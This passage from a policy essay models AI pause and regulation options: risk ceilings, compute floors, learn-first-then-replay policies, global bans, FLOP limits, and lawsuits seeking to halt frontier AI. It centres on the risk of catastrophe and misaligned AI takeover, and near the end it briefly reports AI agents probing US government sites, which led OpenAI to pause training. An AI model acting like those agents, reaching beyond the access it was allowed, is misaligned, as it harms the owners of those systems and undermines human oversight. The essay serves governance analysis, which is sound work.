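The 0.57 requirement can look cautious or very optimistic, depending on the comparison. An 8.3% reduction every month compounds to 64% a year. Bostrom assumed 5% or 10% a year until an AGI system exists, which is a twentieth to a tenth of the scenario's productivity. At 10%, even a lab that did only safety research would need 14 years to satisfy the ceiling. Only Bostrom's initial burst is as fast as this scenario, and it lasts less than four months. The scenario begins when AI can already automate software engineering, and Chen and colleagues' experiments with AI safety researchers make fast progress on some problems believable. But the guarantee requires AI to speed up safety research about as much as supporters of that approach hope.

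Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The minimum learning time lends some support to this complaint, because the labs in this model follow every rule perfectly and still fail below 0.57.

### Learning first, then replaying development

Gan uses the minimum learning time to show when the promises are impossible, and constructs a policy that keeps them to show when they are possible. Under this policy, the lab puts all its compute into safety research for the first 12 months, and its capability doesn't change. It then follows the full-speed path, reaching each milestone exactly one year late.

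Compute has quadrupled during the year of learning, so the capability research in the replay, which would have used 50% of the lab's compute a year earlier, now uses 12.5%. The lab can put the other 87.5% into safety research.

Step hazard doubles the danger while a lab is developing at full pace, so this policy needs one more halving than the minimum. It guarantees both the risk ceiling and the limit on delay if productivity is at least 0.69. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any policy can guarantee both.

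Customers pay for this with 30 months without any service at all. Cheaper versions give them some compute during the replay.

| Version | Productivity needed | Service lost over two years | Service lost over five years | Chance of catastrophe at the assumed productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then all spare compute to safety | 0.69 | 100% | 13% | 2% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then 40% to safety | 1.00 | 52% | 4.1% | 8% |
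| Learn for 12 months, then 5% to safety | 1.08 | 51% | 4.7% | 9%, and breaks the ceiling |

The five-year losses look small because compute keeps doubling and the models keep improving, which makes five years of services worth almost 14 times as much as the first two years. If full-speed development took 36 months instead of 18, the first policy would reduce five-year services by 43%.

A company seems unlikely to survive 30 months without customers, let alone keep doubling its compute. Gan acknowledges that the model takes compute growth as given. A pause in that growth would affect safety only modestly. If compute stood still during the year of learning and then grew as before, the replay would need half of all compute for capability research, and by the same formulas the productivity needed would rise only from 0.69 to 0.78. But the labs would still need funding, and a government that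 wanted this policy would probably have to provide it.

The option in the second row of the table is much less drastic, but it works only if the regulator is sure that safety research is at least as productive as the scenario assumes. Better evidence about productivity is therefore worth a lot of money. Evidence that raised the lowest plausible value from 0.69 to 1 would cut the five-year cost from 13% to about 4%.

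### What a month of pause is worth

Keeping both promises is a minimum, and a regulator may also want to know when extra time reduces risk most. Suppose a lab pauses for a month and afterwards continues exactly as it would have done. Let A be the cumulative hazard still ahead, w the monthly hazard of standing still with the current model, and m the safety knowledge gained in the month. The pause adds w to the total. The knowledge removes a fraction of about m from everything that comes later, which saves mA. The month is therefore worth

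mA − w.

Binder and Bostrom weigh the same kind of gain against outside dangers and ordinary deaths. Here the harm from waiting comes from AI systems that already exist.

At the start of the scenario, with the usual safety research, a one-month pause reduces cumulative hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.12, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. The table applies the formula to later dates. In its last column, the lab moves its capability compute into safety research during the pause and so learns 2.2 times as fast.

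| Pause begins | Hazard ahead (A) | Hazard of standing still (w) | Value with usual safety research | Value with extra safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.39 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Month 12 | 1.23 | 0.018 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Month 15 | 1.05 | 0.051 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Month 17 | 0.66 | 0.183 | −0.13 | −0.06 |

A pause in the 17th month does harm because the current model is by then so dangerous that each month spent with it adds more hazard than a month of research removes.

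If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and every pause is harmful according to the formula. But the formula leaves out the fact that a lab that pauses while its compute grows can go faster afterwards, and so spends less time with its most dangerous models. In the scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything, while the same pause from month 15 raises it by 7.7 points. The early benefit assumes that going faster doesn't make each step more dangerous, which requires Trammell and Aschenbrenner's exponent ζ to be 1. If ζ is higher, the faster progress after the pause could cancel the gain. The AI Futures Project similarly fears that international agreements could leave a large stock of idle chips ready for a very fast takeoff when they end.

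### Is a late pause better?

Bostrom expects the most valuable research to happen once the dangerous system exists, and the AI Futures Project also thinks time is worth more late in the process, when AI can help with the work. Early pauses do better in the table above, but the table is based on the assumptions that research is equally productive throughout and that early knowledge never goes out of date.

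Gan drops both assumptions when modelling a 12-month pause that moves compute from capabilities work to safety research. After the pause, the lab continues along its original path and reaches each remaining milestone a year late.

| Productivity at the end of development | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk from starting now | Fall in risk from the best start |
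|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting helps noticeably only in the last row, where research improves and early knowledge also fades, and even there waiting nine months lowers the risk by only three percentage points. If early knowledge lasts, an immediate pause already cuts the risk to about 15%, which leaves little for better research to remove. However, the burst that Bostrom has in mind may be larger than a tripling, so these figures may understate the value of waiting.

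The last row is still a plausible description of AI safety, since methods that work on one generation of models may fail on the next. If full-speed development took 36 months, waiting would lower the risk in that row by about six points. But the AI Futures Project warns that a government that plans to pause later may change its mind, or may recognize the right moment only after it has passed. Accepting a few more points of risk to avoid that seems reasonable.

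A risk ceiling can rule out dates for starting a pause that would otherwise be good. The pause must begin before risk first exceeds the ceiling, and the lab must learn enough during it to keep every later model below the ceiling. The next table applies both tests to the last row above, where research becomes three times as productive and half of early knowledge fades.

| Ceiling for all companies together | Starting months that keep both promises | Best of these | Fall in risk |
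|---|---|---|---|
| 0.049 a month | None | None | None |
| 0.15 a month | 13.5 to 15.8 | 13.5 | 43.2 points |
| 0.30 a month | 8.5 to 16.7 | 9.2 | 47.9 points |
| 0.50 a month | 0 to 17.2 | 9.2 | 47.9 points |

Under the scenario's own risk ceiling, an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months, almost three times as long as the deadline allows. If knowledge fades at a rate of 0.15 a month, a lab would have to start its pause between months 13.5 and 15.8, a window of about ten weeks. Before then, it would learn too little that still works on the final models, and after that it would already have exceeded the ceiling. A late pause under a tight ceiling is therefore a fragile plan, because a regulator would have to find this window without knowing how quickly knowledge fades.

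### Fixing compute shares or fixing the hazard

Pauses, compute floors and research lags fix how labs use their compute. Capability then advances on the same schedule whether or not safety research works, so the regulator knows the delay in advance but not the risk. A risk ceiling instead fixes the hazard and leaves the delay uncertain. In the scenario, the same ceiling causes a delay of 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

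Gan compares six rules, adjusting the first five so that each delays development by about 12 months. The sixth causes no delay because it only moves compute from customers to safety research. Always going at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the risk ceiling, the lab goes at full speed until risk reaches the ceiling, then slows just enough not to exceed it.

| Rule | Chance of catastrophe if research is a quarter as productive | As productive as assumed | 1.5 times as productive |
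|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 60% | 16% | 7% |
| Pause, with freed compute going to safety | 54% | 20% | 10% |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 69% | 63% | 58% |
| Research lag | 87% | 68% | 55% |
| Risk ceiling | Over 99% | 65% | 15% |
| More compute for safety, no delay | 68% | 46% | 34% |

The ceiling does worst when research is weak, although it is the only rule that directly targets danger. Nothing slows the lab until month 13, and the lab then spends the extra year with models that are already dangerous. The risk in each month stays below the limit, but it accumulates from month to month.

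This problem comes mostly from how the lab complies. A lab that learns for a year and then replays development satisfies the same ceiling and deadline, but at the assumed productivity its chance of catastrophe is 2% instead of 65%. A monthly limit gives a lab no reason to learn first, because early research costs money long before the limit constrains the lab. The AI Futures Project noticed a version of this problem, warning that risk caps may do too little for long-term safety research.

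A monthly limit also permits a lot of total risk. If the hazard stayed at the scenario's ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, higher than at full speed. If three companies each used their full 1% monthly allowance for 30 months, the combined chance would be 59%. The AI Futures Project admits that its cap is enormously high compared with aviation, where US regulators allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours. A limit on cumulative hazard would address both problems, because it bounds the total and rewards a lab for learning early. The same minimum learning time would still apply.

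The AI Futures Project prefers a well-run risk ceiling to compute floors because floors add most of their extra time at low capability levels, when less is at stake. But in most of the scenario's variations, floors work because of that early time, since the knowledge gained then carries forward. The two rules perform about equally if research becomes three times as productive or if its results grow with the amount of compute. Across ten versions of the safety technology, floors lower the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, while the ceiling's effect ranges from a 24-point rise to a 74-point fall.

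Floors can increase risk too. If safety research achieves nothing, they raise the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and the research lag raises it by 17, because a slower lab spends longer with dangerous models. A regulator who is unsure how productive safety research is should still prefer floors to a badly designed ceiling, since floors do harm only when research is almost worthless. The AI Futures Project recommends trying a safety floor of 5% to 20% now, which looks sensible given these numbers.

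### Can anyone measure the hazard?

Auditors can't check a monthly chance of losing control of AI the way they can count chips and check what the chips are running. The AI Futures Project proposes that several outside groups, with the same access as employees, estimate each company's future risk, and that the government take a weighted average of their estimates. At the time of the proposal, the existing outside risk report, by the evaluator METR, contained no numerical estimates.

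Experience can't show in time whether companies are obeying the proposed cap of 1% risk a month each, because the event that would settle the question is the catastrophe the cap is meant to prevent. A year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that they are. If three companies each ran a 5% risk every month, there would still be about a one in six chance of getting through the year without one. At 1% each, the chance would be about 70%.

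Companies would also pressure assessors by arguing that their systems are safe, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it dislikes, since nobody can prove that a judgment was biased. The AI Futures Project concedes both points and says that breaches of compute rules are easier to expose. But under those rules it is still hard to tell safety research from capability research. Requiring publication only partly solves this problem, because a company that has to publish everything may keep its best models and methods out of the safety work.

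If assessors rate the final model half as dangerous as it is, a lab that learns as fast as possible can stop learning 2.9 months too early, and almost ten months too early if they rate it a tenth as dangerous as it is.

Errors of that size are plausible, because experts already disagree by more. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10% for comparable outcomes. Rerunning the scenario with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5% leaves the limits of 0.57 and 0.69 unchanged, but only because the ceiling becomes stricter in proportion. A law would more likely set a fixed ceiling, and the choice of assessors could then matter more than the ceiling's level. With the ceiling held at 1.6% a month per company, a regulator has to demand at least 17 months of learning if its assessors put the risk at 75%,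 but only about six months if they put it at 10%.

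## When a yes-or-no rule may do better than a graded one

A regulator who can't measure how dangerous an AI system is will struggle to enforce a limit on that danger. Some campaigners want a simpler rule: a ban on building superintelligence. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that countries need such a ban to stay in control.

In principle a graded rule can do anything a ban can, since one of its settings is zero, which is sometimes the best setting. A ban can do better only if people can't apply the graded rule as designed.

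### When the best setting is all or nothing

An intermediate setting is best only if the benefit of going one step further equals the downside at some point within the range, which doesn't always happen. In Jones's model, the planner never switches on an AI with a 2% yearly risk, because even the first year of growth is not worth the danger.

In other cases a half measure is the worst choice. Suppose ten countries could each build superintelligence, and each has an independent 20% chance of doing so within a decade unless a treaty binds it. Without a treaty, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Binding one country lowers this by less than three percentage points, because the other nine are still free to build. Once nine have signed, binding the tenth lowers it by 20 points. If each signature has drawbacks as bad as eight points of risk, a treaty with all ten countries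 is worth having, since it removes 89 points of risk and its drawbacks are equivalent to 80. A treaty with five countries removes only 22 points and has drawbacks equivalent to 40, which makes it 18 points worse than no treaty.

Slow safety progress can also lead to an extreme answer. The next table applies the launch-date formula from Bostrom's basic model to three very high starting risks. The model counts only the life-years of people alive today.

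| Yearly fall in risk | Start at 96% | Start at 98% | Start at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never | Never |
| 0.01% | Launch now | 128 years | 229 years |
| 0.1% | 27.4 years | 48.0 years | 58.1 years |
| 1% | 32.4 years | 34.5 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 15.6 years | 15.8 years | 15.9 years |

The starting risk hardly matters if safety improves by 10% a year. But if safety doesn't improve at all, a difference of two percentage points in that risk is enough to change the model's recommendation from launching today to never launching. Nobody can estimate the risk that precisely, so the model is of little practical use in that case.

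### The case for a global ban in the timing model

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nations should ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom says they regard doom as almost certain, so a starting risk of 99% seems to represent their view fairly.

If that risk falls by 1% a year, the best wait is about 35 years. By then the risk will still be 69%, and nearly 60% of the people alive today will have died. Waiting that long gives an expected remaining life of about 200 years, compared with 40 for never launching and 14 for launching today.

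A permanent ban and a 35-year delay require the same policy for the next three decades, but they differ in what would end them. The delay ends when the risk has fallen far enough, while Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration. Bostrom notes that they still seem to want superintelligence eventually, and that they suggest genetically engineering a team of geniuses to help humanity through the transition. According to the website for their book, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, monitoring can't last forever and humanity will need some other way out.

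That plan implies decades of little progress, followed by much faster progress. Suppose the launch risk stays at 99% for 30 years, then falls by 10% a year once the smarter researchers start work. The best launch date is then about 46 years from now, when the risk is 19%, and expected life is about 390 years. On the same timetable, a ban that ends this way is better than launching today if the starting risk is above about 70%. That threshold drops to about 39% with a death rate of 1% a year, which fits the near future better than the model's 2.5%. A person can therefore support a decades-long ban without being nearly certain of doom, even if they count only people alive today.

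A permanent ban is much harder to justify in this model. For a planner who starts with a 99% risk and doesn't know whether safety research works, launching after 16 years gives about 780 expected years of life if the research lowers the risk by 10% a year, and about 22 if it achieves nothing. Never launching gives 40 in both cases, so it is better only if the chance that the research works is below about 2%. Someone who also cares about future generations would want much better odds before launching, but would still gain from keeping the option to launch.

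Yudkowsky and Soares would surely reject a launch at a 69% risk of killing everyone, and so would most people who give any weight to later generations. Binder's rule counts only humanity's survival. If other dangers had a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, a planner following that rule, with the same 99% starting risk and 1% yearly progress, would wait about 240 years and launch at a 9% risk.

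The model also assumes that the planner knows the current risk, but the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that nobody knows where the critical thresholds are. And it assumes that the planner can wait indefinitely, but Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban research partly because further breakthroughs might make it effectively impossible to stop people from building superintelligence.

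If each year of waiting carries a 2% chance that somebody secretly builds a system that kills everyone, the best wait drops from 35 years to about 21, and the planner launches at a risk of 80%. A long ban therefore makes sense only if governments can enforce it. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a ban needs monitoring and strict enforcement, and cite the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as precedents. They offer their own *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* only as an illustration, since they are not policymakers or experts in international law.

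### Why a clear line can be easier to hold

During a complete halt, any large training run an inspector finds is a violation. Under the AI Futures Project's compute floors, the inspector would have to work out whether the run was safety research. A government can also commit to a complete halt more credibly, because outsiders can see at once when it breaks that commitment.

Graded limits are also easier to erode. Suppose that each year a regulator tolerates a 5% overshoot and then treats the new level as the limit. After ten years, developers could be 63% above the original limit, although no single step looked serious.

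Small steps are especially treacherous if nobody knows where the danger begins. If the fatal level of capability is equally likely to be any of the next 20 steps, the first step carries a 5% risk. After ten safe steps the next one carries 10%, and after eighteen it carries 50%. Developers may grow more confident with every step while the danger of the next one rises. (Safe steps are more reassuring if there may be no fatal level at all.)

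But it is hard to draw a clear line around AI capability. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent their systems from causing harm. The nonprofits argue that the companies broke California law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

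*California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on the day of filing. The nonprofits also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research on more capable ones.

A judge would have to decide what "more capable" means. A new model might be better at programming but no better at biology, or equally good at both for a tenth of the cost. The judge would also have to decide how much human direction stops AI research from being autonomous. The order would bind only these five developers and would not remove the danger from their existing models.

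The complaint also cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". If that meant extinction, and safety improved by 10% a year, the recommended wait would be about three years under Bostrom's basic model and about 31 years under Binder's rule. Both results support stopping now, but not forever. If safety improved by only 1% a year, launching at once would be best under the basic model.

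### Limits on computing power

Computing power is easier to measure than capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limiting how many basic arithmetic operations (FLOP) developers may use to train a model. Governments would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. According to the proposal, these measures would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but the political will was missing, and advances in AI could make them less effective.

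A fixed FLOP limit becomes looser as algorithms improve. Suppose that each year developers learn to train an equally capable model with a third of the computation. After five years, a training run at the legal limit would achieve what had required 243 times as much computation at the start. To keep the permitted capability constant, governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. A ban on algorithms research would slow the loosening, but officials can't track new ideas as easily as they can count chips.

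Bostrom fears a sudden advance after a pause because algorithms and chips would keep improving in the meantime, building up unused capacity, or an overhang. The world would have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems first. In an extreme case, the pause would last until superintelligence could run on consumer hardware, when nobody could control who built it.

The size of the overhang depends on what the pause covers. Suppose algorithms keep improving as before and chips give twice as much computation per dollar every two years. After a five-year pause in training alone, the same budget would buy about 1,400 times as much effective computation. If the pause also stopped work on algorithms, it would buy less than six times as much. A government could reduce the danger further by replacing the ban with a speed limit instead of lifting all restrictions at once.

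Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are optimistic that states could verify a ban. They argue that inspections have worked when a technology is easy to distinguish from civilian ones and the economy doesn't depend on it, and that a project to build superintelligence would meet both conditions. It looks doubtful that the project would meet them when commercial companies lead the race. The court order that nonprofits are seeking against OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would stop further development of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). Inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden training from serving customers, which often happens on the same chips.

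Katzke and Futerman also argue that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does and races only because it expects the other to race. Even the winner of a race could lose control of its system, provoke an attack by its rival or end up with a dangerous concentration of power at home.

For example, suppose a state values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 8, a race between both at 3 and holding back alone at 0. It should hold back if it is at least 60% sure that its rival will. If racing alone were worth 12, it should race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. A ban can help in the first case if inspectors can detect a rival's large project more reliably than they can check whether it stays below a permitted level of danger.

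### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A campaign could cause some of these harms even if no pause follows. If governments ignore its warnings and no catastrophe occurs, people may dismiss later warnings. A campaign could also draw attention to AI's strategic importance and so intensify the race between countries. It could radicalize some of its supporters, or lead AI companies to unite defensively and play down the risk.

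If governments impose a pause, development may move abroad or underground. If the pause exempts national security, development may also move into the military, with less public oversight and more emphasis on destructive uses. States that sign an agreement might cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating.

A pause that everyone obeys could still cause a recession, and people who expect less from the future may fight harder over what already exists. The pause would also prolong exposure to dangers that better AI could reduce. Enforcing it might require controls that push politics toward totalitarianism.

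A short pause might also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. This could happen even if nobody were inconsistent. If the people in charge are always healthy and have decades to live, each new group may have its own reasons to wait.

Of these dangers, permanence and heavy enforcement count against bans in particular. But Bostrom also warns of regulation that adds paperwork without making anyone safer, and that danger is greater for graded rules because companies have to document how far they comply.

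How much the dangers on the list matter depends on the starting risk. Suppose it is 50%, and a good pause would lower it by 10% a year for 9.4 years, while a bad one of the same length would leave it at 75%. In Bostrom's basic model, the pause is worth trying if the chance of a bad one is below about a third. At a starting risk of 99%, even a pause that never ends is better than launching now. Someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's view of the risk can therefore accept most of the dangers on the list and still favor a pause.

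Bostrom also compares three ways to pause.

| Kind of pause | What ends it | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading developer uses up its lead | A rival catches up | It needs no regulator | The lead may be only a few months |
| A national moratorium | The government lifts it | It can last longer | Work moves to the military, or the pause lasts too long |
| An international prohibition | The member states lift it | Without military exemptions, it can prevent a shift to the military | It becomes permanent, or work continues in secret and in countries that refuse to join |

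According to Bostrom, a national moratorium is more likely to last too long if it results from a mass movement that stigmatizes superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. He thinks that allowing AGI once it meets safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, but that the standards could be difficult to specify precisely enough.

### Yes-or-no tests on graded measures

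Many actual rules and proposals are hybrids that set a threshold on something that varies by degree, such as capability or computing power.

Other lawsuits seek conditional limits. Claims Journal reports that Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

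Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face attack and moved resources to safety. In September, the company halted training of its latest models again and set a condition for restarting, promising to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, adds that the company expects to need more pauses in future.

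| Rule or proposal | What varies by degree | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits' lawsuit | Capability | Anything above the companies' best systems at filing |
| Treaty proposal | Computation used in training | Training above a FLOP threshold |
| Florida's request | Outside oversight | New OpenAI models without it |
| Eight states' lawsuits | Alignment | Self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned |
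| OpenAI's pause | Confidence in safeguards | Training its latest models until the company is confident |

The easiest quantities to check are often poor guides to danger. For example, a small model with better algorithms may be more dangerous than a large one. Confidence in safeguards is much more relevant, but outsiders can't easily assess it, and OpenAI both judges its own confidence and profits from resuming.

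A regulator could use a FLOP threshold to decide which training runs to examine and expert assessment to decide which may continue. Suppose developers plan 1,000 runs, of which ten are dangerous. If the threshold flags nine of the ten along with 90 harmless runs, experts have to study 99 runs instead of 1,000. One dangerous run would still go unexamined, so the threshold would have to be lower if a single mistake could be fatal.

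AI companies' safety frameworks use similar thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release if a model reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field, and also during development if it reaches "Critical".

A yes-or-no rule also needs a default for unclear cases. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for helping people make weapons of mass destruction, so it applied the stricter safeguards. The eight states' request has an even stronger default, because OpenAI would have to ensure that a self-improving model was aligned before developing it. The request would work as a ban until somebody finds a way to do that.
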